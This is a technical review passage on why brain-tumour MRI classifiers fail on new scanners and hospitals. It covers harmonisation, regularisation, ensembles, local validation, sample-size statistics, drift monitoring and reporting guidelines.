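Suppose a measurement averages 10 for healthy brains on scanner B. A tumour adds 3 and scanner A adds 2. All the healthy scans come from B and all the tumour scans come from A, in equal numbers. The healthy scans then average 10 and the tumour scans average 15.

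If the diagnosis is left out of $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$, ComBat treats the whole difference of 5 as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 12.5. The measurement then no longer distinguishes tumours from healthy brains. Including the diagnosis does not help, because the data determine only the sum of the tumour and scanner effects, which is 5. A tumour effect of 3 with a scanner effect of 2 fits the data just as well as a tumour effect of 0 with a scanner effect of 5.

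A few tumour scans from scanner B would separate the tumour effect from the scanner effect. If they average 13, the tumour effect is 3 and the scanner effect is 2. Scanning the same people on both machines would also show the scanner effect. Nieto and colleagues mention this option but note that it costs money and that scanners drift over time.

Nieto and colleagues measured the damage in data with a strong but incomplete link between site and diagnosis. One site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had 10 patients and 100 healthy people. If the example above had this mix, ComBat would remove a difference of about 4.5 between the scanners instead of 2. The average difference between patients and healthy people would then be 1 instead of 3.

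The table gives the AUCs from their experiments. In a second task, the networks' target was a person's sex, and 95% of one sex came from one dataset:

| Correction | Dementia or impairment, confounded | Dementia or impairment, balanced | Sex, confounded | Sex, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ComBat without the label | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| ComBat with the true label | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
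| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The classifier probably got some of its uncorrected score of 0.81 by recognising the site, since the score on the balanced data was only 0.71. The two versions of the data included different people, so the gap does not measure the effect of this shortcut exactly. But the score after ComBat without the label was below even 0.71, which suggests that ComBat removed information about the disease along with the shortcut.

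If ComBat uses the true label, it needs every test patient's diagnosis before it can correct their scan. This is leakage, and a hospital could not use the method on a new, undiagnosed patient. Fitting ComBat on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets also causes leakage.

PrettYharmonize, the team's own method, corrects each test scan once for every possible diagnosis, classifies all the corrected versions, and uses a second model to combine the answers. On simulated data with site effects but no disease, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On the real data, it improved on simple pooling only when site and class were linked, and in those cases the test scans had the same link. Testing it on scans from a third site without that link would better show whether the improvement is genuine.

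### Varying the images during training

Developers can also randomly alter the brightness, noise and sharpness of training images while keeping their labels. If a blurred and a sharp copy of a tumour have the same label, the network is less likely to depend on sharpness. This takes little effort, but it protects only against changes similar to those in training. Asare varied brightness and contrast by up to 20%, and MedSigLIP-448 still lost 17.8 points on the external dataset.

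Kakon, Jamwal and Singh (2026), in *Improving Cross-Domain Generalization in Brain MRIs via Feature Space Stability Regularization*, went further by penalising changes in the embedding. They scaled each image's brightness by 0.9 to 1.1, added slight noise and blurred it half the time. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the embedding of the original and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ that of the altered copy, the network minimises

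$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.05\left\lVert \frac{\mathbf{z}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert} - \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification penalty. Embeddings of (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1, so their squared distance is 0.08 and the extra penalty is 0.004. Embeddings of (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and add nothing.

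The team trained three networks on the Kaggle composite and tested them on BRISC2025:

| Network | Kaggle test, usual training | Kaggle test, with penalty | BRISC2025, usual training | BRISC2025, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 95.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.7% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |

Accuracy on BRISC2025 rose by 8.2 points for ResNet-34 and 2.5 points for DenseNet-121, but did not improve for ResNet-18. The embeddings of all three models became 20% to 24% more stable on average, so stability alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. For ResNet-34, noise was the most useful single alteration and raised accuracy to 90.8%, but combining all three alterations worked best.

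Kakon and colleagues call BRISC2025 fully unseen, but Fateh and colleagues selected its images from the Kaggle composite. Its test set has 306 meningiomas and 300 pituitary tumours, the same numbers as in the Kaggle test folder that Kakon and colleagues used. This may be a coincidence, but many of the images could be the same. Fateh and colleagues also resized images and adjusted their margins, so the gain may partly measure how well the networks handle familiar images prepared differently.

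Kakon and colleagues state that BRISC2025 played no part in choosing the settings, yet they justify the weight of 0.05 with results that include accuracy on BRISC2025. They trained with one random seed and did not test ordinary training on the same altered images, so the benefit of the extra penalty itself remains uncertain. The method takes few resources to try, but it still needs a test on independent hospital data.

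### Penalising source information and using outlines

A more direct approach trains a second classifier to recognise the source from the embedding, and trains the main network to make that task harder. The main network minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda L_{\text{source}}$$

while the second classifier minimises $L_{\text{source}}$. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need to know the source of every training image, and some versions also need unlabelled images from the new hospital.

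This method has the same weakness as ComBat. If all healthy scans come from scanner B and all tumour scans from scanner A, the tumour classifier and the scanner classifier have the same task. When both perform as well as they can, they have the same penalty $L$, and the main network's objective becomes $(1-\lambda)L$. With $\lambda = 1$ the network learns nothing, and with $\lambda > 1$ training rewards it for discarding information about the tumour. Developers can reduce the risk by applying the source penalty within one class at a time, for example only to gliomas, if scans of that class come from several sources.

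If experts have outlined the tumours, developers can instead penalise the network for responding to pixels outside the outline:

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i (1-M_i)\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $M_i$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and $z_c$ is the score for the correct class. This should work best against cues such as borders and printed text. It can also discourage the network from using swelling or a tumour's position beside the skull, both of which are real evidence. The penalty also cannot be relied on to remove cues inside the outline, as Viviano and colleagues argue, and a scanner changes those pixels too.

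Outlines also take a lot of work to draw. For BRISC2025, Fateh and colleagues had a trained team outline 4,793 images while a radiologist and a physician supervised. About 4.8% of the images needed correction. Tumour-free images have no outline, so developers must decide separately how to treat them.

### Why a plain average held up better

Combining several networks can limit the harm if one of them depends on the scanner. Asare combined six networks in four ways, two of which used validation images from the same collection as the training data to decide how much each network should count:

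| Method | Fitted on validation images? | Internal accuracy | External accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | No | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Majority vote | No | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Stacking (a small model combines the probabilities) | Yes | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Weighted average | Yes | 95.5% | 78.3% |

The weighted average gave MedSigLIP-448 a weight of 0.713 because it did best on the validation images, with only 7 errors in 1,093. ViT-L/16 made only 18 errors on the same images and got a weight of zero, but it was the best network on the external data. The validation images came from the same sources as the training images, so they could not show which network would work well on images from a new source.

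MedSigLIP-448 had a weight of 0.713 in the weighted average, so it determined the answer whenever it gave a class a probability above about 0.70, because that class then had more than half of the total. It usually gave its top class a much higher probability than that, even when it wrongly answered "no tumour". The weighted average therefore classified only 12 more of the 1,675 external images correctly than MedSigLIP-448 did alone. In the plain average, MedSigLIP-448 had a weight of one sixth, so the other five models could override it.

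The plain average did no better than ViT-L/16 alone, but a developer looking only at internal results would have had no reason to choose it. Averaging would not help if most of the networks had learned the same shortcut. Running all six takes about 0.15 seconds per image on the graphics processor Asare used, so training and maintaining them is the greater burden.

### Testing on consecutive local patients

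Even with these remedies, a classifier still needs a test at the hospital that plans to use it. The review *Toward Clinically Dependable AI for Brain Tumors* (2026) cites a network whose accuracy fell from 99.1% on Figshare to 86% on private hospital data.

The hospital should include every eligible patient from a set period instead of picking clear examples. It should also choose slices by a rule that does not depend on the diagnosis, or run the classifier on the full examination. Its report should include patients with metastases or earlier surgery even if the classifier has no label for them, because doctors will see such patients in practice.

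Majib and colleagues tested their classifiers on 682 images from 40 patients at a hospital in Dhaka. A neurosurgeon recommended suitable slices and assigned the labels, so the test did not cover finding the right slice. The variant with the highest internal accuracy, 99.3%, scored 90.5% at the hospital. Another variant scored 99.0% internally and 95.2% at the hospital.

The paper's main hospital result, 95.2%, is probably too high because the team chose the variant that achieved it by comparing several on the same hospital images. The two variants differed by 32 correct answers, and with about 17 images per patient, two patients could account for the whole difference.

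For each scanner, the hospital should report the number of patients, the sensitivity for each tumour type and the specificity for tumour-free scans.

### Setting a local threshold

Thresholds chosen on public data can be almost arbitrary. Asare's networks separated the validation classes so well that a wide range of thresholds gave nearly the same result. The best threshold for "no tumour" was 0.007 for ViT-L/16 and 0.965 for MedSigLIP-448.

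The mix of patients matters too. If $r_k$ is the share of class $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share at the hospital, the corrected probability is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,q_k/r_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j/r_j}$$

Suppose 75% of training images show tumours but only 10% of the hospital's patients have one. A predicted tumour probability of 0.90 then becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36) = 0.25. This formula corrects only for the difference in how common tumours are, and assumes that images of each class look the same as in training.

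The hospital should set the threshold on one group of local patients, based on how many missed tumours it can accept for each false alarm, and then measure accuracy on a different group.

### How many patients are enough

If a classifier is right for 90 of 100 patients, its true accuracy could be well below 90%. For a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ patients, the Wilson 95% interval, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples, is

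$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, this gives 0.885 ± 0.060, or about 83% to 94%. A hospital that needs at least 90% accuracy could not yet tell whether the classifier meets that standard.

The intervals for subgroups are much wider. If the 100 patients fall evenly into four classes on two scanners, each group has about 12 patients. Eleven correct answers out of 12 are compatible with a true accuracy from 65% to 99%.

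Rare diagnoses require the largest samples. Measuring a sensitivity of about 95% to within 3 points takes roughly 200 patients with tumours. If one patient in ten has a tumour, the hospital needs about 2,000 consecutive patients to find that many. It can add older tumour cases to reach 200 sooner, but should report them separately because their scans may come from earlier machines or software.

Extra slices from the same patients can't replace extra patients. If slices from one patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 682 images from Dhaka would provide only about as much information as 76 independent images. The 95.2% result would then have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

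### Monitoring after a scanner or software change

A new scanner, a software update or a different contrast agent can make an earlier test out of date. The hospital should log these changes and repeat the test on new patients after each one. Scanning a few healthy volunteers before and after an update can quickly reveal a change in sharpness or brightness, but not how tumours will look.

Staff can also track the classifier's answers without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it normally answers "no tumour" for 60% of the 200 patients scanned on one machine each month. Chance alone gives this share a standard deviation of

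$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} = 3.5 \text{ points}$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the classifier labelled more than about 70% of one month's patients tumour-free. If 40% of patients had a tumour and the classifier suddenly began to miss 22% of tumours, as MedSigLIP-448 did on the external data, that share would rise to about 69%, which would probably not trigger the alarm. With two months of data, the limit falls to about 67%, so the alarm would probably detect the rise.

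A change in the patient population could trigger the same alarm, which would also miss errors that cancel each other out. The hospital therefore also needs to compare the classifier's answers regularly with final radiology reports and, for patients who have surgery, with tissue results.

### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Two checklists cover much of what researchers should report when they publish a test. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, authors should explain their sample size, describe differences between the development and test data, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The guideline sets reporting standards and does not require an external test.

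Under the 2024 version of CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, authors should describe any testing on external data, or acknowledge the limitation if they did none. They should also report how they validated any explanation methods they used, such as heatmaps. Few brain-tumour studies do this. *Toward Clinically Dependable AI for Brain Tumors* found that only 12 of 100 studies measured how well their maps agreed with expert annotations.

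Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. The regulators ask manufacturers to keep training and test data independent, and to consider whether shared patients, scanning methods or sites could link the two. They also call for monitoring once a device is in use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own version of the principles in January 2025.

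The three national regulators added principles on transparency in 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users about a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, the logic behind its output. A heatmap may help explain that logic, but it does not replace evidence of how the device performs on its intended patients and scanners.
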